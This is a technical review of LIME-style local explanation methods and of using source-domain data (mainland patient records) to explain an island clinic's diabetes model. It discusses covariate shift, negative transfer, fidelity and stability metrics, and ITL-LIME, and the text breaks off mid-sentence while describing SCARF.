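# Using source-domain data to explain a target model: covariate shift and negative transfer in local explanations

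## Local explanations, source data and covariate shift

A local explanation describes how a complex model behaves near one input, usually by fitting a much simpler model to its outputs there. Suppose an island clinic has trained a neural network on a few hundred patient records to predict who has diabetes. The network assigns one patient a probability of 0.8, and the doctor wants to know which entries in the record account for this. The clinic has few similar patients, but a mainland health agency holds tens of thousands of records with the same columns, from a population that differs in age, weight and many other characteristics. Few papers have directly studied whether using such records would make the explanation better or worse.

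The case resembles a real one in *ITL-LIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used records from the mainland United States to help explain diabetes models for the US Virgin Islands and Guam. In the clinic's case, the network is the target model, the patient in question is the explained instance, and the simple model fitted around that patient is the local surrogate.

### How LIME explains one prediction

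Most work on this question builds on LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers that had cited it by January 2025. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only to feed the model inputs and read its outputs, without access to its internals.

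LIME first makes many altered copies of the explained instance and labels each one with the target model's output, so no true diabetes diagnosis is needed for the copies. It then weights each copy with a kernel, giving less weight to copies farther from the original. Finally, it fits a linear model with a limited number of features to the weighted copies, and the doctor reads the coefficients. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

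Formally, the explanation of the prediction at $x$ is

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the target model; for a classifier, $f(x)$ is the probability of the class in question. $G$ is the family of simple models under consideration, and $g$ is one member of it. The function $\pi_x$ assigns the kernel weights, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ under those weights, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates Ribeiro and colleagues take

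$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the same copy rewritten as a list of ones and zeros that a person can read, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall. Their $\Omega$ is infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients. Solving that exactly is intractable, so they first pick $K$ features with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit those $K$ by least squares.

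They also warn that if the target model is highly non-linear even close to the explained instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating the explanation's faithfulness on the altered copies and showing that estimate to the user.

For tables of numbers such as clinic records, how the copies are made matters a good deal. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default software, which cuts each feature into four ranges at the quartiles of a dataset the user supplies. To make a copy, the software picks one of the four ranges at random for each feature, then draws a value inside that range from a truncated bell curve. The readable version $z'$ has a one for each feature where the copy falls in the same range as the patient. A coefficient of 0.12 on "BMI above 31" would mean, roughly, that being in that range adds 0.12 to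 the predicted probability.

A copy's weight depends only on $m$, the number of features on which it falls in a different range from the patient. It equals $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ defaults to $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$ for $d$ features. With this default, the result is less local than the method's name suggests. A copy that differs from the patient on every feature has weight $e^{-2/3}$, about 0.51, compared with 1 for a copy that differs on none. A typical copy differs on three quarters of the features and has weight 0.61. With ten features, about one copy in a million shares all ten ranges with the patient, and the software draws 5,000. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the default samples as closer to a global neighbourhood than a local one, with the weighting as the counterbalance, but this counterbalance is weak at the default width.

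This procedure uses the supplied dataset only to set the boundaries of the ranges and the mean and spread inside each. A few hundred patients are enough to estimate quartiles tolerably well. But the software draws every feature independently, so the copies lose all correlations between features, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out. A copy may have the weight of a large adult and the height of a child, however large the dataset is. The obvious remedy is to replace the artificial copies with real patients who resemble the one whose prediction is being explained. The island has too few such patients to do this, but the mainland has plenty.

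### Two domains and how they differ

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, define a domain as a space of inputs, a space of outputs and a probability distribution over them. Two domains are different if any of these differs. The target domain is the population of interest, here the island's patients. The clinic trained its model on their records and uses it for them. The source domain is a related population with more data, here the mainland's patients. Kouw and Loog give the example of a system for diagnosing heart disease in infants that draws on data from adults.

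In the island case, the columns and the possible diagnoses are the same in both places, so only the distributions can differ. $P_S$ and $P_T$ denote the source and target distributions, $x$ a patient's record and $y$ the diagnosis.

Under **covariate shift**, $P_S(x)\neq P_T(x)$ while $P_S(y\mid x)=P_T(y\mid x)$. For example, mainland patients might be younger on average than island patients, but a mainlander and an islander with identical records have the same risk of diabetes.

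Under **concept shift**, $P_S(y\mid x)\neq P_T(y\mid x)$. The same record goes with one risk on the mainland and another on the island.

Concept shift is a realistic possibility for diabetes. *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk* (Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues, 2021) followed about 1.47 million people in England to find the body-mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) at which each ethnic group develops type 2 diabetes as often as White people do at a BMI of 30. It was 23.9 for South Asian people and 28.1 for Black people. Some Pacific populations, however, carry less fat at a given BMI than European ones, according to the review *Clinical Assessment of Obesity Beyond Body Mass Index*, so an island clinic could not assume that its patients are at higher risk than their BMI suggests.

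Whether a clinic faces concept shift or covariate shift depends partly on which variables it records. If the records omit ethnicity, the English figures describe a concept shift between two towns with different ethnic mixes. If the records include it, much of the difference may become covariate shift, because patients with the same BMI and ethnicity may have the same risk in both towns.

The effect of covariate shift also depends on which columns shift. A patient can be unusual in columns that don't affect a model's output without making the prediction task unusual, as *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* argues for tabular prediction. These columns can still matter for a local surrogate, because an ordinary distance counts every column, including those that don't affect the target model's output. The kernel can therefore place two patients far apart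 even when the target model gives them the same prediction.

The standard correction for covariate shift is the density ratio, $w(x)=P_T(x)/P_S(x)$, which weights each source record by how much commoner such records are in the target domain. If patients over 70 make up 30% of the island's population and 10% of the mainland's, each mainlander over 70 gets a weight of 3 and everyone else gets about 0.78. As *A Brief Review of Domain Adaptation* (2020) sets out, an average over the weighted source records then equals an average over the target:

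$$\mathbb{E}_{P_T}\bigl[\ell(h(x),y)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{P_S}\bigl[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\bigr],$$

where $h$ is any predictor and $\ell$ the loss from a wrong prediction. The identity holds only if identical records carry the same risk in both places, $P_S(y\mid x)=P_T(y\mid x)$, and if the source contains every kind of patient found in the target. It has no term for distance from an explained instance. The density ratio corrects for which population a record came from, whereas LIME's kernel weight concerns how near the record lies to one patient.

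Instance-based transfer selects or reweights individual source records and uses them to help with a task in the target domain. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, distinguish it from methods that carry over features, model parameters or logical relations. In most of that literature, the source records are used with their own labels to train a predictor. To explain a prediction, the clinic would instead pick mainland patients who resemble the patient whose prediction is being explained, run their records through the island's model and add them to the neighbourhood used to fit the surrogate. Each borrowed record is therefore labelled with the target model's output, and the mainland diagnosis is not used in the fit.

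### The negative transfer gap

Borrowed data can do harm. Researchers had used the phrase "negative transfer" loosely for this since 2005, and Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave it a definition that one can measure. Let $A$ be a learning algorithm, $S$ the source data, $T$ the target data and $R_{P_T}$ the risk, meaning the average loss over the target population. The negative transfer gap is

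$$\mathrm{NTG}=R_{P_T}\bigl(A(S,T)\bigr)-R_{P_T}\bigl(A(\varnothing,T)\bigr).$$

Both terms use the same algorithm, once with the source data and once without. Negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive.

Wang and colleagues arrive at this definition by ruling out two alternatives. The first compares the best possible algorithm that has the source data with the best possible algorithm that lacks it. Negative transfer could then never happen, because an algorithm that has the source data can ignore it and so can always do at least as well. The second compares a particular algorithm, given the source data, with the best possible algorithm on target data alone. Nobody can compute how well that best algorithm would do, and a poor algorithm would count as a case of negative transfer even if it never used the source data. Suppose the clinic trains a crude threshold rule on pooled records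 and finds that it does worse than a carefully tuned network trained on island records. The crudeness of the rule may be the whole reason. The clinic can attribute the difference to the mainland data only if it uses the same algorithm in both cases.

The gap also depends on how much target data there is. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a network to classify office objects in photographs from an SLR camera, with Amazon product pictures as the source. With labels for 10% of the target training photographs, adding the source raised accuracy by 28.4 percentage points. With labels for half of them, the network trained on target data alone was good enough that adding the same source lowered accuracy by 4.6 points.

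Wang and colleagues also tested something close to pure covariate shift by corrupting source images with noise, rotation and flipping while leaving their labels alone. None of the three methods they tested showed negative transfer. Even with every source image eligible for corruption and 30% of the target photographs labelled, the source data still improved accuracy by 6 to 8 points. Calling this even mildly encouraging for the clinic would be too much, because it comes from a single pair of domains that they chose for being unusually similar. Caution is also needed because a linear surrogate with a handful of coefficients usually isn't flexible enough to fit both domains at once, as a deep network is.

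The definition carries over to explanations if infidelity to the target model takes the place of prediction error. This step is an adaptation; Wang and colleagues define the gap for predictors only. Let $E$ be an explanation method that returns a surrogate for $f$ at $x$, and let $Q$ be a fixed set of target inputs near $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x)=I_Q\bigl(E(f,x,S,T)\bigr)-I_Q\bigl(E(f,x,\varnothing,T)\bigr),\qquad I_Q(g)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{z\in Q}\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2.$$

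A positive gap means that the borrowed instances made the surrogate less faithful to the target model around this patient. The requirement to hold the algorithm fixed here means holding the explanation method fixed, with the same kernel, cap on features and rule for choosing neighbours. If the clinic compares ordinary LIME with a method that uses mainland patients and also measures distance in a new way, the difference in infidelity is not the gap. The set $Q$ must also stay fixed, because scoring each surrogate on its own neighbourhood would include the mainland patients in only one of the two tests.

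The adapted gap is easier to work with than the original in one respect. Zhang and colleagues observe that the original gap is sometimes impossible to compute because labelled target data are lacking. An explanation method can always get labels, since the target model will label any input, but it may not have enough realistic island patients to put in $Q$.

### Fidelity, stability and robustness

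Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. The quantity $I_Q$ above measures its absence. For classifiers, Raza and colleagues use two other scores, both of which treat the target model's output as the truth. The first is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the inputs that both models call diabetic, $FP$ those that only the surrogate does and $FN$ those that only the target model does. The second is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the surrogate scores a random input from the target model's diabetic class above a random input from its non-diabetic class, with ties counting half:

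$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr\bigl(g(z_+)>g(z_-)\bigr)+\tfrac12\Pr\bigl(g(z_+)=g(z_-)\bigr).$$

AUC and $F_1$ can disagree badly. A surrogate that returned one tenth of the target model's probability everywhere would have a perfect AUC, but with the usual cut-off at one half its $F_1$ would be zero, and its coefficients would be far too small. Since the doctor reads the coefficients, a high AUC alone is weak evidence of a good explanation. Agreement with the patients' real diagnoses is a separate measure, because a faithful surrogate reproduces the target model's errors.

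Stability is how far repeated runs on the same instance give the same explanation. (Knab and colleagues use the word more widely, to take in changes to the input and to the model.) Raza and colleagues measure it with the Jaccard coefficient. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of the $k$ most important features from two runs,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

They set $k=3$ and run each explanation five times. With three features, the coefficient can take only four values: 1 if the sets agree, 0.5 if they share two features, 0.2 if they share one, and 0 if they share none. It ignores the order of the features and the size and sign of their coefficients, so two runs could score 1 even if age raises the risk in one and lowers it in the other. Any method with no randomness also scores 1, whatever the quality of its explanations.

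Robustness concerns what happens when the input itself changes a little. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate,

$$L(x)=\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2},$$

where $e(x)$ is the list of importance scores for the instance $x$ and $B_\epsilon(x)$ contains every input within distance $\epsilon$ of it. If two patients are 0.1 apart and their score lists are 0.08 apart, the ratio for that pair is 0.8; $L(x)$ is the largest such ratio. Low values mean robust explanations. For categorical records, where tiny changes make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum over real instances in the test set that lie within $\epsilon$.

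The estimated maximum depends on the search method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimiser to search for the worst nearby input, with a limit of 40 evaluations for LIME. Raza and colleagues added small random noise to the record and averaged the estimate over five rounds, which will tend to miss the worst case. Garreau and von Luxburg show that default LIME's explanation depends only on the ranges into which the patient's values fall, so it can change completely when a value crosses a boundary. Two patients on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close, so the ratio has no upper limit.

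Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of $L$ is ideal and use it only to compare methods. A method that returned the same scores for every patient would achieve $L=0$ but be useless. They also leave partly open whether an explanation should be robust where the model is not. If the clinic's network changes its behaviour sharply at a certain blood pressure, a faithful explanation has to change there too. A surrogate smoothed by thousands of mainland records could score better on robustness because it missed that change.

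## The case for using only the target model and target data

Transfer learning is usually a response to a shortage of labels. The island clinic had that shortage when it trained its network, because every training record needed a real diagnosis. It has no such shortage when it explains the network, because the network labels the points, and the clinic can generate as many as its computing time allows. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) relies on querying the target model many times. The paper isn't about borrowing source data, but its assumption supports a strong argument against doing so, because mainland records would supply inputs that the clinic can make itself.

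The clinic can also place those inputs as near to the patient as it likes, whereas the most similar mainlander may still be ten years older. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, take this route. Where LIME scatters its copies widely and discounts the distant ones, they pick a random direction $s$ and a random distance $r$, and put a point at $x+rs$, where $x$ is the explained instance. The distance comes from the distribution

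$$F(r)=\frac{\int_0^{r}K(u)\,u^{d-1}\,du}{\int_0^{r_{\max}}K(u)\,u^{d-1}\,du},$$

where $K$ is the kernel, $d$ the number of features and $r_{\max}$ the edge of the neighbourhood. The factor $u^{d-1}$ allows for the larger volume of the outer shells. The points then follow the kernel already and need no weights.

An earlier method, LEMON, combines the same sampling with a linear surrogate. Across five datasets and three kinds of target model, its error was 47% lower than LIME's on average. Shrestha and colleagues' own method, which also replaces the linear surrogate with a piecewise-linear one, cut the error by 65%. For a neural network on a diabetes dataset, narrowing the kernel width from LIME's default to 0.1 reduced LIME's root-mean-square error from 0.242 to 0.018 and LEMON's from 0.145 to 0.015. Narrowing the neighbourhood therefore mattered more here than changing the sampling. But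 Shrestha and colleagues scored every method on 50,000 new points from the same ball that LEMON and their own method sample for training. This is a fair test of faithfulness close to the patient, but the test points did not have to resemble real people.

Sampling closer to the instance being explained does not always give a better explanation. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its output changes in steps. Within a small enough distance of the instance, that output is constant, and a linear surrogate fitted there would give every feature a coefficient of zero.

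Artificial points can also separate the effects of correlated features. Suppose the network uses BMI and ignores waist circumference, and the two rise together in every patient near the one in question. Real neighbours, whether from the island or the mainland, cannot show which of the two the network uses. A copy of the patient with a different BMI and the same waist circumference can show this, because only BMI has changed.

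### Generated inputs and real ones

But such a copy may describe a person who could not exist. The clinic's training data did little to determine the network's outputs for impossible patients, so a surrogate fitted to those outputs may poorly describe the network's behavior on possible ones.

Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's copies differ from real data. They used a two-sample test built on the maximum mean discrepancy,

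$$\mathrm{MMD}(X,Z)=\sup_{\phi\in\mathcal{F}}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{X}[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{Z}[\phi]\bigr),$$

which is the largest gap that any function $\phi$ in a rich class $\mathcal{F}$ can produce between the average over the real inputs $X$ and the average over the copies $Z$. With a suitable class, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The test rejects the hypothesis of identical distributions, here at the 5% level, when the estimated gap is too large to put down to chance.

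Their text experiment used newsgroup posts about atheism or Christianity, with 1,079 for training and 717 for testing. The target model was a support vector machine, a standard classifier. For each test post, they compared the $n$ nearest training posts with LIME's copies of that post, which had some words deleted. At $n=2$, the test found a difference for 417 of the 717 posts (58%; their table gives 57%). It found one for 681 posts at $n=5$ and for all 717 at $n=20$. The target model's outputs on the two sets also differed for 239 posts at $n=2$ and 515 at $n=20$.

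For images, they explained Inception V3's classifications of a sample of about 200 ImageNet pictures. Finding true nearest neighbours among the training images would have taken too much computing, so they used random training images from the predicted class. From $n=5$ upwards, the test found a difference for every picture in their tables.

The reported divergence also grows with $n$, but this is probably an artefact. In the ImageNet experiment it is 6.56 at $n=50$, 13.16 at $n=100$ and 65.32 at $n=500$, almost exactly in proportion to $n$. A difference between two averages should not double when the sample size doubles, so the reported figures probably include a factor of $n$. If so, the underlying difference stays about the same, and the rejection rate rises to 100% because larger samples make that difference easier to detect. The larger neighbourhoods in the text experiment are also hardly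 local, since 500 posts are nearly half the training set.

Some difference was bound to appear. A copy made by deleting words never contains a word that the original lacks, and almost any real neighbour does. It matters more whether the difference makes explanations worse, and here the study found much less. Akhavan Rahnama and Boström score fidelity as

$$\frac{1}{|f(x)-g(x)|+1},$$

and conclude only that "in some cases" shift goes with lower fidelity. They call the fidelity itself little better than random. So the study shows convincingly that LIME's copies are unlike real inputs, but gives only weak evidence that this harms the surrogate.

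If an engineer wants to find out which columns the network reads, the explanation should cover everything the network does, including its behaviour on impossible patients. Such an explanation is less useful to a doctor who wants to know how the prediction would change for a slightly different patient, because only possible patients matter to that question. Akhavan Rahnama and Boström suggest sampling real training instances near the explained one. Others have kept the artificial points and tried to improve them.

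### More copies and better distances

LIME's explanations vary from run to run because it draws its copies at random. Zhou and colleagues ran it 100 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset, with 1,000 copies each time, and only three features appeared consistently in the top five.

More copies reduce this noise. A theorem in *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that the coefficients settle around a fixed limit as the number of copies grows, and *GLIME* (2023) contains a similar result. In the image theorem, the number of copies enough to guarantee a given precision includes the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width. This factor is about 55 at $\nu=1$ and about 9 million at $\nu=0.5$. These are worst-case guarantees, and far fewer copies may be enough in practice, but they suggest that making LIME local by shrinking the kernel takes more copies than drawing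 them nearby.

Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, works out how many copies are enough. The lasso adds features one at a time, choosing whichever correlates most strongly with the error that remains. If the top two candidates are nearly level, a fresh set of copies could reverse their order. S-LIME therefore accepts the leader only if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat s^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the two estimated correlations, $\hat s^2/n$ is the estimated variance of their difference with $n$ copies, and $Z_\alpha$ is a cut-off from the normal distribution (1.645 for $\alpha=0.05$). If the test fails with a p-value of $p$, S-LIME starts again with $n(Z_\alpha/Z_p)^2$ copies. A p-value of 0.2 with 1,000 copies would call for about 3,800. Two equally important features would keep the procedure running indefinitely, so the user sets a maximum.

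In Zhou and colleagues' hardest experiment, a recurrent network predicted sepsis from 600 inputs per patient. Over 20 runs, the average Jaccard coefficient for LIME's top five features was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. S-LIME, which could use up to 100,000 copies while LIME used a fixed 1,000, raised these to 1.0 and 0.78. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit such a network at all, and they don't measure fidelity. Adding copies brings the explanation closer to its limit but doesn't make the copies more realistic. If they are unrealistic, the explanation converges to a surrogate fitted to unrealistic patients.

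*ALIME* (Shankaranarayana and Runje, 2019) keeps LIME's random points but measures distance differently. It first trains a denoising autoencoder on the target model's training data. This network takes records with a little random noise added, compresses each into a short list of numbers, and learns to rebuild the original from that list. ALIME then generates a large pool of points from a Gaussian distribution, compresses them and the explained instance, and measures the distance between each compressed point and the compressed instance. It keeps the nearest points and gives them weights that fall exponentially with distance.

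The compressed space may not give unrealistic points less weight, even though it is meant to follow the shape of the real data. A denoising autoencoder learns to ignore small departures from realistic records, so it may place a slightly unrealistic patient record right beside a realistic one.

Shankaranarayana and Runje tested ALIME on three medical datasets with 699, 583 and 155 patients. It fitted the target model more closely than LIME did on all three, and its coefficients varied less over ten runs. But one of their two fidelity scores measures the fit on the same generated points that the surrogate trained on. That may explain their remark that adding points improves stability but lowers local fidelity, because a surrogate with few points to fit will match them closely whether or not it describes the model well.

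In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) tried to make the samples more natural. They first trained a random forest to tell apart the crescents in "two moons", a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane. Around each of 50 query points, they drew samples uniformly from a small square, then reshaped them towards the real distribution with a quantile transformation, which maps evenly spread values onto an estimate of how the real values are spread. As they increased the number of quantiles from 2 to 100, the samples matched the real distribution more closely, and the surrogate's coefficients moved closer to those of a surrogate trained on real samples.

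Kleinlein and colleagues found that similar data gave similar surrogates, a result they concede "may seem somewhat trivial". It does seem trivial, and they also treat the surrogate fitted to real samples as correct, which is the point in dispute.

Their image experiment is more informative. LIME usually hides a patch of the picture by filling it with its average colour. Kleinlein and colleagues instead blurred the patch, added noise or changed its contrast, and replaced LIME's cosine distance with a measure of how similar two pictures look to people. They then compared the explanations of each clean photograph and a distorted version. The perceptual distance brought the two explanations closer on average in every setting. Matching the change in the patches to the kind of distortion helped with the cosine distance, but apparently not with the perceptual one. These results are evidence about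 robustness, but they don't establish whether the explanations were more faithful to the model.

### Using the clinic's own records

A clinic could avoid artificial points and fit the surrogate to its own training records. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, first group the records by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each record as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. They cut the resulting tree where the gap between successive merges is widest. DLIME then finds the cluster containing the training record nearest to the explained instance and fits a linear regression to all the records in that cluster.

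Nothing in the procedure is random, so repeated runs give the same explanation. Over ten runs on one case for each combination of dataset and model, the Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard coefficient) was always 0, against 9% to 58% for LIME. Zafar and Khan report no measure of fidelity. The neighbourhoods are very coarse, because the tree gave only two clusters on all three of their medical datasets. One dataset had 80 complete records of hepatitis patients with 20 features. With 80% of those records used for training and split between two clusters, the regression had at most 63 patients from whom to estimate the effects of up to 20 features.

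Shankaranarayana and Runje object to using training records at all, because a model can act as a lookup table on its training set, making its outputs there a poor guide to its behaviour on new cases. This is a real concern for a network trained on a few hundred patients, since its predictions may be far more confident for them than for anyone else. The objection doesn't apply to mainland records, which played no part in training, or to island records that the clinic held back from training.

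Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019), in *RL-LIM*, choose training records by learning which ones produce faithful surrogates. A neural network $q$ looks at an explained instance $x$, a training record $z$ and the target model's output $f(z)$, and gives the record a weight between 0 and 1. They train $q$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x),g_x(x)\bigr)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\bigl[q(x,z,f(z))\bigr],$$

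where $g_x$ is the surrogate fitted with those weights and $\ell$ is its error at $x$. The second term penalises the use of many records, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. During training, the method picks records at random according to their weights, fits a surrogate to them and rewards choices that brought the surrogate's output close to the target model's. The explained instances in this phase come from a separate "probe" set. For a new patient, the method computes the weights once and fits the surrogate.

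The later version of the paper, *LIMIS*, reports tests on five datasets with between 39,644 and 603,713 records. Its fidelity score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant. On a dataset of Facebook comments, with a boosted-tree model as the target, LIMIS scored 0.71 and LIME 0.22. MAPLE, an older method that uses an ensemble of trees to choose training records, scored 0.68, so real records may account for most of the gain in this test. But real records can do much worse than artificial ones if they are chosen badly. With a different boosted-tree model on the same data, MAPLE scored −3.23, while LIMIS scored 0.43 and LIME 0.22.

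These scores compare the surrogate with the target model only at the explained instance, where the two could match by chance even if the surrogate's slopes are wrong. Two further checks make this unlikely for LIMIS. In most tests, its error hardly rose at nearby points, and on synthetic data with known coefficients, it recovered those coefficients far better than LIME did.

### When the target set is small

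These methods have no settled ranking. Knab and colleagues found that half of the LIME variants in their survey had no public code, and that many papers compare a new variant only with plain LIME. Papers that include another variant often choose S-LIME because its code is available. Newer work continues to improve both the samples and the surrogate. *ABLE* (2025) stresses that a surrogate's quality depends heavily on the points used to fit it. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) replace the linear surrogate with a tree-shaped neural network. They also say that DLIME's main limitation is that it may miss subtle patterns in the model.

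For the island clinic, the important difference between the methods is how much they have to learn from patient records. S-LIME and ball sampling need almost nothing beyond the network, so a small dataset barely affects them, but they do nothing to make the sampled points realistic. ALIME, DLIME and LIMIS use patient records to decide what counts as a neighbour. Raza and colleagues argue that such methods weaken when records are few, because an autoencoder may fail to learn patterns that generalise and clusters become unreliable. Zafar and Khan acknowledge this weakness in DLIME, and Zhou and colleagues add that DLIME performs worse when few real points lie near the explained instance.

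The evidence for using only the target model and target data is weaker than the argument for it. ALIME beat LIME on the hepatitis data with only about 108 training patients. The LIMIS experiments come closest to a direct test, because they vary the number of training records on synthetic data. The average error in the coefficients fell from 0.60 with the fewest records to 0.40 with more and 0.29 with the most. With the fewest records, two simpler ways of training the same selector had lower errors, about 0.50 and 0.51.

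A few hundred records are too sparse to give a patient many close neighbours. Suppose the clinic has 300 records with ten columns, and the surrogate needs 20 real neighbours. If the records were spread evenly, a box around the patient would have to cover 76% of the range of every column to contain 20 of them. Real columns are correlated, so real neighbourhoods are tighter, but many of the 20 would still be quite unlike the patient. With 30,000 records from a population like the island's, the figure would fall to 48%.

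## The case for borrowing source instances

A patient has closer neighbours in a larger dataset, and the mainland has the larger dataset. Raza and colleagues argue that a clinic in this position should fit the local surrogate to real records from both places. The clinic needs the mainland's records because each one is a combination of features that a real person had. It doesn't need the mainland's labels, since its own network can label any input.

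LIME draws each feature separately, so the combinations of values in its artificial copies don't come from real people. The mainland dataset that Raza and colleagues used has 96,738 records, and it probably includes many people similar enough to the patient whose prediction is being explained to show, for instance, what glucose levels go with that patient's age, weight and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over the past two or three months).

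Covariate shift weakens this argument less than one might expect. If 70-year-old smokers are common on the mainland and rare on the island, the mainland records overstate how common they are on the island, but still show that such people exist and roughly what their other measurements are. Raza and colleagues don't make this point, though it supports their case. However, the relations between measurements can also differ. Body fat at a given BMI varies between populations, so a glucose level that is typical of a mainlander with a BMI of 32 may be unusual for someone with the same BMI on Guam.

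ITL-LIME (ITL stands for instance-based transfer learning) combines ideas from DLIME and ALIME, which use only the target data. Like DLIME, it clusters real records, but it takes them from the source data, where they are plentiful. It also follows ALIME in measuring distance in a trained network's representation space, but trains the network on source and target records together.

### Choosing a mainland cluster

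An invented patient with only two features, an age of 60 and an HbA1c of 6.4%, illustrates the steps. The island's network gives this patient a 0.8 probability of diabetes. A ten-year difference in age will count as the same distance as a one-percentage-point difference in HbA1c.

ITL-LIME begins by dividing the source records into $K$ clusters with the K-medoids algorithm, which looks for

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_K}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{x\in I_k} d(x,c_k).$$

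Each $c_k$ is a medoid, a real record at the centre of its cluster. $I_k$ is the set of source records in that cluster, and $d$ is a distance. The algorithm first picks $K$ records at random as medoids. It then assigns every other record to the nearest medoid, and in each cluster it chooses the record with the smallest total distance to the others as the new medoid. It repeats the assignment and update steps until the medoids stop changing or it reaches a set number of rounds.

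The more familiar K-means algorithm uses averages as cluster centres, and an average may not match any real person. Raza and colleagues prefer medoids because each one is an actual record that a doctor can look at. They set $K=15$ after a silhouette analysis, which checks how much closer each record is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The clustering does not use diagnoses.

ITL-LIME then selects the nearest medoid that has the same label as the explained instance. Suppose the mainland records form three clusters. One medoid is a 62-year-old with an HbA1c of 6.3% and no diabetes, at a distance of 0.22 from the patient. Another is a 55-year-old with an HbA1c of 6.9% and diabetes, at a distance of 0.71. The third is a 30-year-old with an HbA1c of 5.2% and no diabetes, at a distance of 3.23. The patient's label is diabetes, so ITL-LIME selects the 55-year-old's cluster, even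 though the 62-year-old is nearer. It borrows that cluster's records whatever their diagnoses, because the label rule applies only to the medoid.

Mainland diagnoses affect only this step. The paper doesn't specify whether the explained instance's own label is the patient's true diagnosis or the network's prediction. For a new patient, the clinic would have only the prediction.

The label rule could also leave very few clusters to choose from. Suppose one mainlander in ten has diabetes and the medoids are like a random sample in this respect. Fifteen medoids would then include one or two people with diabetes on average, and none about a fifth of the time. Every patient the network classifies as diabetic would get one of those one or two clusters, however poor the match. Raza and colleagues don't say what happens if no medoid has the right label.

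They also do not compare clustering with the simpler option of searching the whole source dataset for the records nearest to the patient. A patient near the edge of a cluster may have closer neighbours in an adjacent one. The 15 clusters hold about 6,400 mainlanders each on average, so sharing a cluster with the patient is only a loose kind of similarity.

### Adding the island's own patients

ITL-LIME next finds the $k$ target records nearest to the explained instance and joins them to the borrowed cluster:

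$$I^{x}=I^{x}_{\text{source}}\cup I^{x}_{\text{target}}.$$

The size of $k$ depends on $\xi$, the ratio of source records to target neighbours. Raza and colleagues recommend a ratio of 1:0.5, 1:0.75 or 1:1. Suppose the chosen cluster contains four mainlanders, including its medoid. At 1:0.5, the method adds two island patients, making six records in all.

A linear surrogate with two features has an intercept and two slopes to estimate, and two island patients can't determine all three. To get more data, the clinic could borrow mainland patients or include islanders who are less similar to the patient. Whether the mainlanders are a better choice depends on how similar they are to the patient, so the method needs a way to measure similarity across the two populations.

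### How SCARF learns a distance

Raza and colleagues take their distance measure from SCARF, a method for learning from tables without using labels. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) designed it to prepare a neural network for classification, particularly when most records lack labels. The network learns to recognise altered versions of a record.

For a record with $M$ features, SCARF picks $\lfloor cM\rfloor$ of them at random, where $c$ is the corruption rate. It replaces each one with a value drawn at random from the same column of the training data. Raza and colleagues use $c=0.6$, so SCARF replaces one of the two features in the example. The 55-year-old medoid with an HbA1c of 6.9% might become a 63-year-old with the same HbA1c. In the real diabetes data, which has ten features, SCARF would replace six.

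Each record and its corrupted copy form a positive pair. A record and the corrupted copy of some other record form a negative pair. Both versions pass through an encoder, which turns a record into a list of numbers, and then through a smaller network called the head. If $z_i$ is the head's output for record $i$ and $\tilde z_j$ is its output for the corrupted copy of record $j$, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

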